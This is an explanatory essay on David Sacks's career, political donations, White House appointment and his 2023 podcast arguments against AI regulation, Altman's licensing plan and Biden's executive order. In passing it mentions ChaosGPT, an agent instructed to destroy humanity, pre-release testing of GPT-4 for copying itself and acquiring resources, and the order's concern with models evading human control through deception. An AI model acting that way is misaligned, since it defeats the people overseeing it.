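# David Sacks's career and views on AI before the White House

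## From PayPal to the Trump campaign

David Sacks is an American technology founder and investor. On 5 December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump named him White House AI and Crypto Czar, an informal title for a post Trump created for him, advising the president on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. Sacks left the post in March 2026 but still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. He came to the White House from business, having also co-hosted a popular podcast and done a lot of political fundraising, so his early views on AI are those of an investor with money in the field.

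### PayPal, Yammer and Zenefits

Sacks studied economics at Stanford and law at the University of Chicago, then worked as a consultant at McKinsey. He left in 1999 for Confinity, a start-up founded by Max Levchin, Peter Thiel and Luke Nosek. He and Thiel had already written *The Diversity Myth*, a 1995 book against multiculturalism at Stanford. Confinity's successful product was PayPal, a way of sending money by email, and Sacks led its design. He later ran sales, marketing, customer service and anti-fraud operations as chief operating officer. PayPal went public in February 2002, and eBay bought it that October for $1.5 billion. Its early staff, of whom Thiel and Elon Musk are the best known, went on to start and finance many other companies, and the press called them the "PayPal Mafia".

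After the sale, Sacks produced the film *Thank You for Smoking*, a satire about lobbying, and in 2006 he started Geni, a family-tree website. Geni's employees built a tool for sending each other short updates at work. In 2008 Sacks and Adam Pisoni turned it into a separate company, Yammer.

Yammer was a social network for use within companies. Anyone with a work email address could open a free account and join a private network limited to addresses from the same employer. Employees invited their colleagues, and the employer paid only if it later wanted administrative control. Purchasing departments had usually chosen business software for employees. Yammer passed eight million users in about four years, on roughly $142 million of venture capital, and Microsoft bought it in July 2012 for $1.2 billion.

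Sacks's next job was at Zenefits, which gave small businesses free personnel software and earned commissions as the broker for their health insurance. He invested in the company in December 2014 and became its chief operating officer. By early 2016 state regulators were investigating insurance sales by unlicensed staff, and the board asked Sacks to replace the founder, Parker Conrad, as interim chief executive. Over ten months he negotiated a resolution with insurance regulators across the country and moved the business towards paid software subscriptions, then handed over to Jay Fulcher. *PC Magazine* rated the new software the best of its kind. BuzzFeed reported that the company was losing more than $200 million a year.

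Conrad called the change of leadership a "coup", and the grievance resurfaced in July 2024, when a post about Kamala Harris set off a public quarrel between Sacks, Conrad and the start-up investor Paul Graham. Confino (2024) covered the quarrel in *A post about Kamala Harris pushed a long-simmering feud between tech execs*. Sacks's job at Zenefits was to make peace with regulators, and by most accounts he did, so his time there probably doesn't explain his later hostility to AI regulation.

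### Craft Ventures and Glue

In late 2017 Sacks and Bill Lee founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that mostly backs young companies selling business software or running online marketplaces. The firm raised $350 million for its first fund, $500 million for a second in 2019, about $1.1 billion for two more in 2021, and about $1.3 billion for another two in November 2023, or about $3.3 billion in all.

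Bloomberg Businessweek's *David Sacks Tried the 2024 Alternatives. Now He's All In on Trump* (2024) lists Craft's holdings as including three Musk companies (SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company), Reddit, the productivity software firm ClickUp, and Vanta, which automates compliance paperwork. Craft also made money on the scooter company Bird when it went public in 2021. Bird filed for bankruptcy two years later. Sacks had also made early personal investments in Uber, Airbnb and the data-analysis company Palantir.

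It is harder to say how much of this was a bet on AI. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes Sacks as an investor with extensive holdings in AI and crypto. But the profile appeared nineteen months after the appointment, so it is weak evidence of what he and Craft held in December 2024.

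Sacks founded Glue in 2021 with Evan Owen, a former colleague at Craft, and it opened to the public in May 2024. It is a workplace chat application in which employees can call an AI assistant into a conversation. Because the company built on AI models rather than training them, Sacks had a direct interest in their price and availability and a business reason to want many suppliers.

### All-In and its audience

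*All-In* is a weekly podcast that Sacks and three other investors began recording remotely in March 2020, early in the pandemic. Jason Calacanis, who backs start-ups at their earliest stage, moderates. Chamath Palihapitiya runs the investment firm Social Capital, and David Friedberg runs a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses. The hosts discuss and argue about the week's news in markets, technology and politics, often for ninety minutes or more.

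By June 2024 the show had about 420,000 followers on Spotify, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. That is modest for a national political programme, but the listeners included a large share of the people who start and fund technology companies. The hosts began an annual conference in 2022, and the first admitted about 700 people. By September 2024 about 1,950 people were paying $7,500 each to attend.

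Sacks used the show to argue for less federal spending and lighter regulation and, from late 2022, argued often and at length against American military aid to Ukraine. He sometimes departed from the right, taking a libertarian line on free speech and dismissing conservative outrage over campus protests about Gaza as "snowflakery". *Bloomberg Businessweek* found that Republicans opposed to Trump were reluctant to discuss Sacks in public, partly because they feared being berated on the podcast. Nitish Pahwa argued in *Slate* in January 2023 that the conversation was less free-ranging than its hosts thought and often fell back on familiar conservative talking points.

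Two months later, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The bank served start-ups and their investors, and most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023. Sacks publicly demanded that the government protect depositors before the markets reopened on Monday, and warned that the run would otherwise spread to other regional banks. On Sunday evening, the government guaranteed every deposit but did not protect the bank's shareholders. Nobody has shown that the appeals from Silicon Valley changed the decision.

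Michigan Public (2025) described Sacks as one of the loudest voices for a bank rescue and connected this with Trump ally Steve Bannon's fear that Sacks and his allies might seek a public bailout if the AI boom collapsed. The implied charge, that Sacks wants government out of the way until his own industry needs money, seems about half right. Stopping bank runs is a long-accepted role of government, and a person can support it while also wanting light rules for software. But the depositors had chosen to leave large uninsured sums in one bank, and the guarantee protected them from losses.

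### The political giving

Published totals for Sacks's donations differ, partly because of election law. An individual may give a federal candidate's own campaign only a few thousand dollars per election. Larger sums go to party committees, to joint committees that divide a cheque between candidate and party, or to super PACs, which can take unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate their spending with the candidate. A report that someone "gave $50,000 to" a candidate usually does not distinguish between these recipients.

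Sacks reportedly gave $50,000 to support Mitt Romney, the Republican nominee in 2012. Reports differ on how much he gave to support Hillary Clinton in 2016. Bloomberg Businessweek puts it at $33,400, while Jacobin's *Tech Turncoats* (2024) puts it at $70,000, close to a total that others have drawn from Federal Election Commission records. The smaller figure was that year's limit on a gift to a national party committee. The larger total is close to twice that amount, $66,800, so it may count the same money twice, once when it reached a joint committee and again when it was transferred to the party. Sacks later described the Clinton gift as a favour to a friend who was hosting a fundraiser. His wife, Jacqueline, gave $50,000 to Trump in 2016.

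Sacks donated to neither side in the 2020 presidential race. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, he said that Trump had "disqualified himself" from national office. For a while he funded recall campaigns in California. One removed three San Francisco school board members, and another failed to remove Governor Gavin Newsom. Sacks gave $180,000 to the Newsom recall, according to Jacobin. *Tech Turncoats* lists that donation under the 2024 election cycle, but the recall vote took place in September 2021.

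Sacks gave more to national politics in 2022, putting more than $1 million into Senate races. That spring, he and Keith Rabois, another PayPal veteran, sponsored a fundraiser for Republican Senate candidates, including J.D. Vance in Ohio and Blake Masters in Arizona. Bloomberg Businessweek puts his total contributions to national candidates in 2022 and 2023 at almost $2 million and says most of it went to Vance. Sacks and his wife also supported Democrats. They gave Senator Kyrsten Sinema $11,600, the legal maximum for two people, days after she resisted abolishing the filibuster, and they supported Representative Ro Khanna, who had objected to Twitter's suppression of a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

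Some of the money passed through Purple Good Government PAC, a committee that Sacks created and that he and his wife mainly fund. It received $780,200 in 2022, according to federal filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Purple Good Government Pac (Purple Pac; Pggpac; Ppac)*. In late October that year, it sent $250,000 to Saving Arizona PAC, which backed Masters.

Jacobin says Sacks gave the committee $375,000, which matches the total in the individual filings. The committee took in $125,000 in the first half of 2023, $50,000 in the second half, and $200,000 in early 2024. ProPublica gives total receipts of only $202,900 for the 2024 cycle because its headline total leaves out 2023.

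Sacks supported several candidates for the 2024 presidential nominations. On 24 May 2023 he moderated the live Twitter audio event at which Florida Governor Ron DeSantis announced his run for president. Technical failures spoiled the event. Jacobin reports that Sacks gave $50,000 to support DeSantis. That is far above the limit for donations to a campaign, so most of it must have gone to another committee. The *Never Back Down* page on LittleSis, a database of political connections, lists Sacks among the donors to that super PAC, which supported DeSantis.

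A month later Sacks hosted a $10,000-a-plate fundraiser for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. On 27 June 2023 Purple PAC gave two gifts of $3,300 to Kennedy's campaign and $93,400 to a committee called Common Sense. The payments total exactly $100,000, which looks like a single commitment split between a campaign and an outside group, although the filings alone do not show that Common Sense supported Kennedy.

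DeSantis and Kennedy are an odd pair to support, but a person familiar with Sacks's thinking told Axios that he saw both as part of a coalition for liberty and against censorship and war (*The big-money donors backing DeSantis — and RFK Jr*, 2023). Sacks told Bloomberg Businessweek that he cared more about issues than candidates. His record fits that claim fairly well from 2022 onwards but poorly before then, since Romney and Clinton shared hardly any of these causes.

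### The June 2024 fundraiser and the endorsement

Vance, by then a senator, persuaded Sacks to support Trump. Fox News reported that in March 2024, hours after Trump secured the Republican nomination, Sacks met Vance and Donald Trump Jr. at a Washington hotel and signalled his support. The same month, Vance helped arrange a $93,400 donation from Purple PAC in support of Bernie Moreno, a Senate candidate in Ohio. Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which reported the donation, described Sacks as a bridge between Silicon Valley wealth and Republican politicians.

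The fundraiser for Trump took place at Sacks's house in San Francisco on 6 June 2024, a week after a New York jury convicted Trump on 34 felony counts. *Trump in liberal San Francisco for high-dollar tech fundraiser* (Ulmer, 2024) describes the invitation, which named Sacks, his wife and Palihapitiya as hosts. Tickets started at $50,000. A $300,000 ticket included a photograph with Trump, and couples could pay $500,000.

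The evening raised about $12 million. Sacks afterwards told Fox Business that the original goal had been $5 million, according to *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump* in The Western Journal, a strongly conservative outlet. Expectations had risen by the day of the event, and a source had told Ulmer to expect between $10 million and $15 million.

The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* put attendance at the dinner at about 80, including executives from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the Winklevoss twins and some leaders of AI companies. Trump spoke for about an hour, partly on AI, cryptocurrency and deepfakes. The dinner raised more than eight times the $1.4 million that people in communications and electronics, the sector that includes technology companies, had given to Trump and groups supporting him that year by late May.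 They had given $18.1 million to Biden's side over the same period.

Sacks argued on *All-In* that many people in Silicon Valley concealed their real political preferences. The Los Angeles Times analysed donors in the area who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 and found that about 3% gave to Trump in the following cycle. This does not refute Sacks, because people who hide their views will avoid donations that anyone can look up. But it does mean that few donors switched openly, and the dinner's ticket prices suggest that those who did were very well off.

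A couple of hours before the guests arrived, Sacks posted a formal endorsement of Trump on X. The post, which Fox News quoted, gave four reasons: economic policy, foreign policy, border policy and what he called legal fairness. Sacks wrote that voters had lived through four years each of Trump and Biden, and that in technology "we call this an A/B test", a trial of two versions of a product to see which does better. His four reasons did not include AI or cryptocurrency, the two subjects Trump would assign him six months later.

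Two weeks after the dinner, Trump was a guest on *All-In*, where he said that foreign students who graduate from American colleges should automatically receive a green card, something technology employers had long wanted. *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024) opens with a remark Trump made on a podcast that month, "I love David's house." On 15 July Sacks spoke on the first day of the Republican convention in Milwaukee. He attacked the state of San Francisco and argued that the United States had "provoked" Russia into invading Ukraine; he later denied that delegates had booed him for it. Trump chose Vance as his running mate the same day.

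Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump that summer, after the fundraising dinner. Mathews treats the dinner as the moment an existing split in Silicon Valley became public, which seems safer than saying Sacks caused the split. Rising interest rates, a frozen market for new share offerings and the Biden administration's actions against mergers and crypto companies had already given investors their own reasons to back Trump.

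### The appointment

In June 2024 Sacks told Bloomberg Businessweek that he did not want to run for office and that the life of a political appointee such as an ambassador sounded like "a lot of glad-handing", but on 5 December he accepted an appointment. In the announcement, Trump said Sacks would guide the administration's policy on AI and cryptocurrency, work on a legal framework for the crypto industry, protect free speech online and steer the government away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". Sacks was also to lead the council of science advisers.

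Nover explained in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* that the job was part-time and Sacks would remain at Craft. He could do both as a "special government employee", a category meant for outside experts, who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year, with or without pay. Sacks needed no Senate confirmation and was exempt from some of the financial disclosure required of full-time officials. The criminal law against officials acting on matters in which they have a financial interest still applies, but the government can waive it in a particular case.

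Critics objected that a working venture capitalist would be shaping the rules for companies in his own portfolio. Partners in a venture firm normally take a share of the profits when its holdings rise in value, so Sacks could profit directly from lenient rules for AI or crypto start-ups. The public would also see less of his finances than of a cabinet secretary's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he had confidence in the integrity of such appointees. This reply is weak because personal integrity does not remove financial incentives or make up for limited disclosure, and Altman ran a company with a large stake in the policies at issue.

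The better defence is that people who understand a new industry have usually invested in it, so a government that excludes them will know less. Shontell (2025) was still asking about this a year later in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* Before taking office, Sacks and Craft sold the cryptocurrency they held directly, but Sacks kept his investments in crypto start-ups. A single White House announcement could change the price of the cryptocurrency within minutes. The start-up stakes are slower to sell, and their value may depend even more on government decisions.

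## The 2023 argument over a government AI regulator

Twenty months before the appointment, Sacks argued at length against a government regulator for AI on All-In Podcast's *E124*, released on 14 April 2023. The four hosts debated whether AI systems should need official approval before release. Palihapitiya wanted a regulator, Sacks and Friedberg opposed one, and Calacanis ended up somewhere in between. The published transcript does not label the speakers, two of whom are called David, but the hosts address one another by name often enough to show who took which side. The show notes from All-In Podcast (2023) put this part of the episode at about 35 minutes.

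### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

The hosts were reacting to AutoGPT, a free program about two weeks old. It let a language model write its own next request, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT waits for the user to write one. The user supplied a goal, and the program broke it into tasks, worked through them and added new ones as results came in. Sacks described a friend who had used it to plan a wine tasting in Healdsburg, north of San Francisco, for a group with children. AutoGPT found a venue with a lawn and a bocce court, and drew up a schedule and a budget.

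Somebody had also released ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT instructed to destroy humanity. It failed, and one of the hosts pointed out that its plan included obeying the law to avoid prosecution. Palihapitiya still took it seriously as showing what a person with bad intentions might attempt.

Sacks expected slower progress than Palihapitiya did. He said earlier in the episode that AI was still years from replacing whole teams at a start-up and was for now a tool that gave people leverage. He also thought reliability would come slowly, and that a system that took two years to reach 90% might need another two to reach 99%. Much of his case against early regulation depended on this forecast.

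### Palihapitiya's proposal

That week Palihapitiya had posted his proposal on Twitter, where it drew more than 1.2 million views. He wrote that new drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that aircraft and securities have their own regulators, and that AI would need one too. He said the FDA's process looked like the best model.

He assumed regulation was coming anyway and feared Congress would stretch an old law to cover AI. His example was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress had never managed to update it for social media, so elderly Supreme Court justices had to guess how it applied. The FDA, by contrast, hires specialists and has several routes to approval, some taking days and others years.

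Friedberg pressed Palihapitiya on what the agency would inspect. Palihapitiya, who had once run Facebook's platform for outside developers, said the company ran their code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to see what it did before allowing it onto the site. He wanted the government to make the companies that supply computing power do the same with AI, under a new body staffed by experts. People could still run what they liked on their own machines, much as a chemist may make a compound without permission to sell it.

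Friedberg doubted that anyone could enforce this. He argued that a person planning harm would not rent servers from Amazon, and that a model such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, might fit on a hard drive. To stop people running such models, he said, the government would have to monitor the open internet. He preferred to punish harmful acts, as the law already does with computer hacking. Palihapitiya replied that the United States could block traffic from foreign addresses it did not trust, which nearly concedes Friedberg's point.

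### Sacks's case and the replies

When Calacanis asked whether AI should have something like the FDA, Sacks answered, "I don't think we know how to regulate it yet." He said the others were describing an AI more powerful than any that existed. He imagined telling a future AutoGPT to plan an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and said the technology was nowhere near that. But he said he believed AI would become that powerful, so he and Palihapitiya disagreed mainly about timing.

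Sacks's most specific objection was that nobody knew what an AI regulator should test for. AI had no agreed equivalent of the double-blind trial used for drugs, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the treatment. He said a reviewer looking at AutoGPT would find it harmless in 99.9% of cases and could only speculate about the rest.

Palihapitiya called the idea that nobody could test AI "laughable". He said the FDA has no single standard either, since each company negotiates with the agency over what its trial should measure. He thought engineers from OpenAI and its rival DeepMind would find a test if they had to agree on one.

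He was right that standards can develop. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The AutoGPT example is a harder problem, because the program that planned the wine tasting and the one told to destroy humanity were nearly the same software with different instructions. Testing in a sandbox can show what a system is able to do, but not what its users will later ask of it. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against Palihapitiya's idea of finding out whether an agent was "good or bad", but much weaker against a test for particular dangerous abilities.

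Sacks also argued that software had flourished for 25 years because of permissionless innovation, meaning anyone could build and release a product without first asking the government. If developers had to go to Washington for approval, he said, big donors and the politically connected would get their projects through, while the next Mark Zuckerberg, working in a dorm room, would not know how to compete. He pointed to the drug industry, where a new company needs hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody starts one in a garage.

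Palihapitiya answered that drug trials are expensive because they test new compounds on hundreds or thousands of people of different ages and backgrounds. He said a sandbox test might take weeks, and accepted that it would cause small developers some friction.

That is a fair answer on cost, but it does little to address political influence. Sacks was well placed to know how access works. Fourteen months later, leaders of some AI companies came to his fundraising dinner for Trump. An agency that could delay a product for months would give companies a strong reason to buy that kind of access.

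The dorm-room example is a weaker part of the argument because it fits only some kinds of AI development. AutoGPT was a hobby project, and Palihapitiya's plan would have covered it. But training a leading model was already far beyond any student, and Altman said that spring that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A rule limited to models on that scale would not apply to dorm-room projects, though it could still affect companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

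Sacks also warned that an FDA-style regulator would destroy American innovation in AI while other countries carried on. Palihapitiya expected those countries to set up AI regulators too, as they had for medicines, with a good deal of overlap in the rules. China was moving faster than the United States to regulate AI. Three days before the episode, its internet regulator had published draft rules requiring a security assessment before a company offered generative AI to the public. The final rules that summer were looser, so the Chinese government may also have worried about falling behind. Sacks had a point about competition, but he was too sure that only America would restrict AI.

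Sacks saw other ways to deal with misuse in the meantime. Prosecutors could go after people who used AI to commit crimes. The large companies had trust and safety teams to limit misuse, although Sacks said "trust and safety" had been a "euphemism for censorship" in the past. The police would also get their own AI tools. If someone created fraudulent websites in bulk, he thought, police AI would probably find them easily.

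Calacanis also favoured self-regulation, and compared it to the film industry's age ratings, which the studios created themselves. Another host asked whether Sacks was willing to trust OpenAI with a responsibility to society, and Sacks said he wanted to see how far the companies got. He later became warier of self-regulation, and by August 2026 he was warning that an industry body for AI could start out voluntary and end up mandatory, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

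Sacks cited Bitcoin as a precedent for defensive technology. He recalled that critics had once said it was useful only for crime, and that the company Chainalysis then learned to trace illicit payments, which led to many prosecutions. The comparison is not very reassuring, because investigators could work backwards from Bitcoin's permanent public record of every transaction, and AI models leave no such record. Even with that record, a theft from the online drug market Silk Road, which the hosts later discussed, took years to solve. Catching the culprit years later is also a poor remedy for the crashed planes and failed power grids that the other hosts had in mind.

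### Speed and the worst outcomes

Calacanis and Palihapitiya thought Sacks was underestimating the pace of AI progress. Calacanis said something astonishing came out every 48 hours, and the pair argued that six months of progress in AI might equal ten or twelve years in other fields. They also thought hackers would soon need no technical skill. Palihapitiya imagined someone giving an AI agent a known flaw in Windows and telling it to bring down a plane. Calacanis imagined an agent that built thousands of fake bank websites, worked out which emails fooled people and emptied their accounts.

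Sacks replied that they were assuming abilities that did not yet exist. While they were talking, Calacanis found a new post by a developer whose agent could build and publish a website with user logins. Sacks said, correctly, that this was far from bringing down the banking system. But he agreed that progress was very fast, and said that "we are on a bullet train to something", though he did not know what.

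Fast progress in AI is a reason to avoid detailed rules, which will soon be out of date. But it also makes waiting riskier, because it leaves less time between when regulation is premature and when it is too late, and an agency takes years to set up. Sacks said several times that he was not ruling out regulation forever. He wanted to keep watching how people misused AI and what safeguards the industry developed, but he never said what finding would change his mind.

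Palihapitiya's last argument was that if AI reached human-level general ability and went wrong, the results would be so bad that preventing them was "worth slowing some folks down". Sacks repeated that it was too early and that other countries would win, but he did not really address the point about severity. Learning from mistakes is a sensible way to deal with fraud, because banks can repay customers and tighten their checks, but a bad way to deal with harm that nobody can undo. Sacks had already granted that AI would one day be powerful enough to cause such harm.

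### Altman's licence and the charge of capture

A month later, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of the leading AI company, proposed a regulator at a Senate hearing. He said government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). His proposed agency would license powerful systems and could "take that license away", as thezvi quoted two years later in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts.

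The *All-In* hosts discussed this three days later in episode 129. The show notes from All-In Podcast (2023) describe Altman as "playing chess with regulators" and list a "regulatory capture angle". Regulatory capture occurs when established firms shape rules to serve themselves and burden newcomers. An automated digest, All-In Podcast Summary's *E129* (2023), quotes Sacks as saying that Altman "went straight for the end game", meaning capture. Such digests can mix up speakers, so the exact words are uncertain, but Sacks has made the same charge repeatedly since then.

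A licence brings costs, such as lawyers, tests and audits, that are no lower for a small company. OpenAI, with billions of dollars from Microsoft, could pay them more easily than a new rival. Officials would also need technical advice on what to test, and the companies with the most advanced models would be the obvious source. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and run, would have particular trouble because they cannot recall a model or supervise its users once copies are in circulation.

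Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, made the same argument that September. He said leading AI companies were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat" (Fortune, 2023).

Altman's testimony does not fully support this charge. He told the senators that new rules should not stop the work of smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers, and that the strictest licensing should apply only above some threshold. He said it would be easiest to base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model, but he preferred to base it on the model's abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Such a rule would at first have applied to OpenAI and a handful of rivals.

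The licence was a much smaller threat to the student in the dorm room than Palihapitiya's plan. It most threatened companies a step or two behind OpenAI, because they would have to cross the threshold to compete. Open-source models would also reach it as they improved. Since computing power gets cheaper, the limit would catch more developers every year unless the agency kept raising it. Sacks's suspicion was reasonable, but whether the licence would have entrenched OpenAI depended on details that Altman had not settled.

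The other witnesses' testimony also suggests that the proposal was not simply what the industry wanted. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older and larger company, wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release.

Whether the policy was good did not depend on Altman's motives, since a licence might protect both the public and OpenAI's market share. Sacks had his own interests, through Craft and Glue. Firms can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate them, and Sacks did not address this danger in his argument against approval.

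Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told the Senate that ill-considered regulation could slow the United States in its race with China (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). The change makes it less likely that he was deeply committed to licensing in 2023. But it also counts against Sacks's theory, because OpenAI had more competitors by 2025 and so more to gain from keeping them out. Altman may have been telling senators what they wanted to hear both times.

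By then Sacks was in the White House, and he soon made the same charge against Anthropic, another leading AI company. In October 2025 he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he objected on *All-In* to any system in which companies "have to go to Washington to get permission" to release models. The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) published the remark, which closely resembles what he had told Palihapitiya three years earlier.

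### The pause letter and SB 1047

Musk took a very different position on AI risk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models (Fortune, 2024). The April 2023 debate took place about three weeks after the letter was published. Sacks's case against approval would apply more strongly to a pause, because a pause stops everyone.

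The 2023 argument is less useful for judging SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state to sue if they failed to and serious harm resulted. It set up no approval process, and its threshold of $100 million in training costs was far above anything a student could spend. Someone who agreed with everything Sacks said in episode 124 could still support the bill, or reject it as a first step towards licensing. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

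In September 2026, Sacks still preferred remedies after harm occurs. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own but should stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets injured people sue a manufacturer (Constantin, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

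## Biden's executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. The *All-In* hosts had argued in April about a hypothetical regulator, and now they had an actual policy to debate. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can rely only on powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it.

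### What the order required

The strictest provision applied to companies building, or intending to build, a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. A model counted as dual-use if it performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

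*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training of the AI models it covered, who held the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), how they protected them, and how the models did in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a thousandth of that for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence.

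Most of the other provisions gave work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. It also had to study ways of labelling AI-generated content. The equity provisions dealt largely with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. A new White House AI Council, made up of agency heads and presidential advisers, would coordinate the agencies' work.

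### What Sacks said

The hosts discussed the order for about 21 minutes in All-In's *E152* (2023), released on 3 November. Calacanis was away, and Friedberg led the conversation. The transcript does not label the speakers, but Friedberg hands over to Sacks by name just before the main criticism, and both co-hosts later credit Sacks with it.

Sacks said Biden's executive order listed horrible things that would happen unless wise people in central government guided AI, and that none of them had happened yet. He said AI had been "convicted of a pre-crime", a term from *Minority Report*, a story in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.

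Sacks contrasted this with the personal computer, crediting a blog post by Steven Sinofsky, a former senior Microsoft executive. Sinofsky had looked back at books from the early days of computing that predicted the end of privacy, among other disasters. No president had responded by guiding the development of the microprocessor. If one had tried, Sacks said, IBM would happily have helped write the rules, and the industry would never have achieved what it did.

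Sacks took more of his case than that one comparison from Sinofsky's post, *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), which also contains the pre-crime image, the charge of regulatory capture and a count of 29 officials who would oversee AI.

Sacks's second complaint was about who had influenced the order. *Variety* had reported that Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. Sacks suspected that lobbyists from the big technology companies had asked for rules that would keep out new competitors, and that the White House was spreading the film story to hide this. He thought open-source software was one of their main targets, because a company such as OpenAI, which keeps its models closed, would want to "pull up the ladder" before open-source models gained momentum. Sacks had a commercial interest in the success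 of open-source models through Glue.

Third, he predicted that technology companies would eventually be unable to keep up with so many agencies writing their own AI rules and would "cry uncle", begging for a single agency to deal with. The result would be a "federal software commission", which would regulate software as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telecoms and the FDA regulates drugs. He said it would cover all software because every technology company was adding AI to its products and nobody could say where AI ended and ordinary software began. That would threaten the permissionless innovation he had defended in April.

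One of the others asked whether the White House had caused the confusion on purpose, so that the industry would ask for regulation. Sacks doubted it was that deliberate. He thought Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris believed in central planning, or perhaps saw it as a way to attract campaign contributions.

### Where his co-hosts differed

Friedberg objected that the government should regulate outcomes, not methods. He said the law could forbid using software to impersonate someone for fraud, and courts could apply that cleanly. Rules about the size and design of models, he argued, would look "medieval" in three years. He also criticized the labelling of AI content, asking whether a Pixar film or an auto-tuned song would count.

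Palihapitiya still wanted regulation. He had met Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, early in the process, and thought the final document was a "kitchen sink" to which anyone with access had added something. He had asked for a few specific kinds of AI product to be tested in a sandbox before they went on sale, and the order did not provide for that. He was disappointed that it did not create the approval agency that Sacks feared it would lead to.

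### The criticism against the text

The order did not cap the size of models or require approval before releasing one. The blogger thezvi, who worries a great deal about AI risk, concluded in a close reading titled *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded reports, nearly all from within the government. A company above the threshold had to disclose what it was doing and could then continue. "Pre-crime" is a poor description of this disclosure requirement, since the police in the story the term comes from imprison people.

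The comparison with the personal computer has the same weakness. Sinofsky asked readers to imagine a legal limit on the speed of early microprocessors, or a rule that only IBM could build large databases. A fairer equivalent would have been a rule requiring the makers of the few largest computers to report them to the government. The US government also interfered with computing more than the comparison suggests. During the Cold War it required licences to export powerful computers, and it long treated strong encryption as a munition, as Sinofsky recalls.

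Sinofsky's argument about timing is better. Microsoft began its big security programme when the PC was about 20 years old and its failures were well known, and he doubted that anybody could write useful safety standards for AI without comparable experience. This is a good reason to expect the first tests to be bad, but a weaker objection to collecting reports, which are one way for a government to get that experience. Ian Betteridge, quoted in *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I*, replied that almost every field of research has some regulation, and that nobody may build an experimental nuclear reactor wherever they like.

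Friedberg and Palihapitiya both said that a company would have to report once its model passed a certain number of parameters, or weights. They had misread the order, understandably, because its definition of a dual-use model mentions "tens of billions of parameters", but the working threshold for reports was computing power. The difference was large in practice. The largest version of Llama 2, the free model that Meta had released that July, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion words or pieces of words. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each of these gives a total of roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

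Friedberg made other mistakes. He thought the "chief AI officers" would regulate private companies, but their job was to manage their own agencies' use of AI. The labelling provisions led to guidance and to labels on the government's own content, but did not require private companies to label anything. His question about Pixar was still a good one, because the order defined synthetic content as anything algorithms had significantly modified or generated, which would cover a lot of ordinary photo editing.

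One host, probably Sacks, said that companies employing foreigners on advanced AI would now be creating a national security threat, while the Justice Department was suing SpaceX for not employing enough of them. But the reporting rule covered foreigners who rented computing power from American cloud companies, not a company's foreign staff. Another part of the order was meant to make visas easier for AI specialists to get.

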